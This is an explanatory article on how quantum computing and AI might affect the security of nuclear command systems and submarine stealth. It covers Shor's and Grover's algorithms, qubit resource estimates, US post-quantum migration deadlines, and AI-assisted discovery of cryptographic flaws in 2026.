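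The next remainder is 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Its length, four, is the period. Because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1 exactly, and that number splits in two:

7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50

The number 15 divides the product of 48 and 50 but neither number alone, so each must share one prime factor with 15. The two primes are 3, the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, and 5, the largest that divides both 50 and 15.

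Some bases fail because their period is odd. Others have an even period but still give a useless result. With base 14, for example, the period is 2, but the last step gives only 1 and 15. When a base fails, the user tries another.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for RSA-2048 may be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer can work on a combination of a huge number of powers at once, but a measurement gives only one result, not all the remainders. The algorithm makes the possibilities interfere, like overlapping waves, so that the measurement is likely to give a number from which an ordinary computer can recover the period. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which sets out the argument in computer-checkable form, puts the chance of recovering the factors after a correct quantum run at 99 per cent or more.

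A version of the same algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key method. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer would be enough to break them.

### Why symmetric ciphers are safer

Symmetric ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) have no comparable pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's search, which reduces the number of guesses to roughly its square root. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so Grover's search would need about 2⁶⁴ steps.

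Even at one step every millionth of a second, which is unrealistically fast, the search would take more than 500,000 years. A million machines working together would finish only about a thousand times sooner. A 256-bit key raises the number of steps back to about 2¹²⁸.

A quantum computer poses little threat to a military communications link if both ends receive a long secret key in advance. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, encrypted messages with tapes of random keys that each side used once and then destroyed. No computer can break such a system if the keys stay secret.

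### What an enemy could read or forge

Governments publish almost nothing about how they encrypt nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so outsiders cannot say which links depend on public-key methods. The launch order may be among the messages least exposed to quantum attack, because it goes to a small number of known recipients who can receive keys and codes in advance. An American president proves his identity with codes printed on a card.

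The equipment around that order is more likely to be vulnerable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists everyday uses of elliptic-curve methods, including checking software updates, confirming that a computer starts up with genuine software, protecting web traffic and letting administrators control servers remotely. Armed forces need all of these too.

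Some official evidence indicates that vulnerable methods remain in military networks. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the protection of American classified systems, urged their operators to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told them in its guidance to find and remove several methods the government has not approved. This suggests that officials expect to find some of these methods in use, but not that any of them protects a nuclear link.

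With a stolen private key, an enemy could sign a false software update for a radar or a communications terminal, and the equipment would accept it as genuine. The update might shut the equipment down or feed false data to the officers using it. Breaking the encryption would still leave other barriers, such as delivering the update, which is difficult if the equipment has no connection to outside networks.

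Reading messages requires only a copy of the traffic, not access to the equipment. NSA (2026) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption cannot protect the copies they already have. The value of those copies depends on how long the secrets stay useful. A submarine's position intercepted in 2026 would be worthless if decrypted in 2040, but a warhead design or the plan of a command bunker might still be useful.

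NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) pairs this danger, "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later", with one it calls "Trust Now, Forge Later". The second is a particular problem for weapons. The part of a device that checks its software is often built into the hardware, and replacing it may be expensive or impossible. Missiles and submarines stay in service for decades, so equipment bought in 2026 could still be in use when someone can forge the signatures on its software.

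Reading a rival's messages might calm a government by showing that an alarming exercise was only an exercise. The greater danger comes from a country that suspects its own orders are no longer secure. It may doubt that it could retaliate, and could react by giving more people the authority to launch, even if nobody had broken its codes.

### How large a machine it would take

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which make errors far more often than the parts of an ordinary computer. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable logical qubit. Much recent progress has come from finding ways to do the same calculation with fewer physical and logical qubits.

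*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) compares its design with a 2019 estimate by Gidney and Ekerå, under similar hardware assumptions. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a different type of qubit, which naturally suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | about 20 million | 8 hours |
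| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | RSA-2048 | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.66 days |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | about 611,000 | 1.25 hours |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites even lower estimates of under 100,000 physical qubits for breaking RSA-2048 and as few as 10,000 for running Shor's algorithm on a machine that uses individual atoms as qubits. The lowest figures depend on the most optimistic assumptions. The cat-qubit estimate, for instance, doubles to about 45,000 under less favourable conditions, and atom-based machines run more slowly than superconducting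 ones.

Existing hardware is much smaller. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest machines at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and the best demonstrations at up to 96 logical qubits. Even the easier target, an elliptic-curve key, needs at least 1,200 logical qubits in Babbush and colleagues' design, more than twelve times as many as have been demonstrated.

The machine would also have to keep working through tens of millions of operations. Hughes (2026) reported in November, in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, that the company Quantinuum had reached a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000. Even if that rate applied to every operation, a calculation with 70 million operations would have about 350 failures. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had used logical circuits for a computation beyond the reach of leading simulations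 on ordinary computers. This was an advance, but the computation did not involve code-breaking.

The estimated requirements for a code-breaking quantum computer have fallen by a factor of at least twenty since 2019, and quantum computers have improved too, but these figures don't show when such a machine will be built. Future progress may be harder to follow. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their design, publishing only a mathematical proof that it exists, and argue that others should stop publishing such details. A government that built a code-breaking machine would have an even stronger reason to keep it secret.

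### The deadlines for replacing encryption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers. It relies on mathematical problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve efficiently. NIST, the American standards institute, has approved several such methods, and the United States has set dates for adopting them.

| Systems | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New national security systems | support quantum-resistant methods | 1 January 2027 |
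| Older national security systems | phase out | 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | quantum-resistant exchange of keys | 31 December 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | quantum-resistant signatures | 31 December 2031 |

The two civilian deadlines come from *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 22 June. The order leaves national security systems to a separate schedule. Under American law, these include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon and systems for commanding military forces, so NC3 belongs on that stricter schedule.

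The civilian deadline for key exchange sensibly comes before the one for signatures. An enemy can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a powerful enough quantum computer, but it cannot forge signatures until then. Hardware that nobody can update is an exception, so the NSA wants buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Google has set a 2029 target for its own move. He also quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne, who wants organisations with sensitive data to move faster but recommends "a measured approach" for most users. A rushed replacement can introduce faults, and in a nuclear command system a fault that blocks a genuine message could be as serious as broken encryption.

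### The weaknesses that AI found first

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a future American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher who did not specialise in that kind of cryptography, the model effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

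No deployed system used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, considers the episode encouraging because the review process caught the flaw in time. He is right about HAWK, and human researchers had broken earlier candidates too, including one in an hour on a laptop. But the same ability to find flaws is less welcome when the target is already in use. The result was also easy to confirm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys.

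On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed more serious findings. They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. The companies did not name the affected methods, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses and that the public faced no immediate threat. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

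Officials at the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices had given a similar assessment three days earlier. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A weakness can make an attack easier while leaving it far too difficult to carry out. But the absence of a "widespread" threat does not rule out a threat to a few valuable targets, and nuclear command systems would be among the most valuable.

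There is some doubt about the replacements too. In the same week, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. The company found no practical attack, but Otto quotes it as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. He presented this research as the background to the NSA's warning, but Anthropic and OpenAI say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. NIST (2026) reviewed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards. The safest approach for equipment that must last thirty years is to let the owner change the encryption more than once.

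### Whether quantum sensors could find submarines

The fear about submarines is that a better sensor could reveal where they are, which is a separate problem from encryption. Much of a country's ability to retaliate depends on these boats staying hidden.

Navies already search for submarines using aircraft with magnetic sensors, which look for the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum sensors can measure weaker disturbances, but a submarine's magnetic field fades with the cube of distance. If one sensor works at 500 metres, a sensor a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far, or 5 kilometres.

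Even that would leave a lot of ocean to search. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour and scanning a strip 10 kilometres wide would need 200 hours to cover a million square kilometres. A submarine moving at only 9 kilometres an hour could travel 1,800 kilometres in that time.

Sceptics add that background disturbances often limit detection more than a sensor's sensitivity does. Waves, minerals in the seabed, passing ships and solar activity disturb the magnetic field, and a better sensor also picks up more of these disturbances. Navies can also reduce the magnetism of their hulls. Gravity sensors have little to detect, because a submerged submarine weighs about the same as the water it pushes aside. Its overall gravitational effect almost cancels out, and what remains fades quickly with distance.

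The case for concern is stronger near ports and in narrow straits, where submarines have to pass and many drones or fixed sensors could compare readings to remove background noise. A rival could then try to follow a submarine out to sea. This would matter most to Britain and France, which may have only one missile submarine on patrol at a time. Quantum sensors could also help submarines hide, because more precise navigation would let them stay submerged longer before checking their position by satellite.

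### Whether quantum computing belongs beside AI

Guterres said, in the present tense, that AI and quantum computing are compounding the nuclear threat. That is defensible for AI, which armed forces already use in and around their command systems. It is true of quantum computing only in the narrow sense that rivals may be storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. Nobody can yet use a quantum computer to read or forge anything that an ordinary computer could not.

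A government can replace its encryption without a treaty, an inspection or a rival's consent, but updating software will not give a leader more time to judge a warning of attack. Replacing encryption is slow and expensive, and a country that does not finish before a large quantum computer arrives could face serious danger, though most of that danger is avoidable.

Governments have to act years before a quantum computer can threaten encryption, so a warning that waited until then would come too late. This is the best reason for mentioning quantum computing at the conference, which next meets in 2031, after most of the American deadlines. But AI was the more urgent part of Guterres's warning, even on encryption, because the discoveries of 2026 suggest that it may threaten some codes before quantum computers do.
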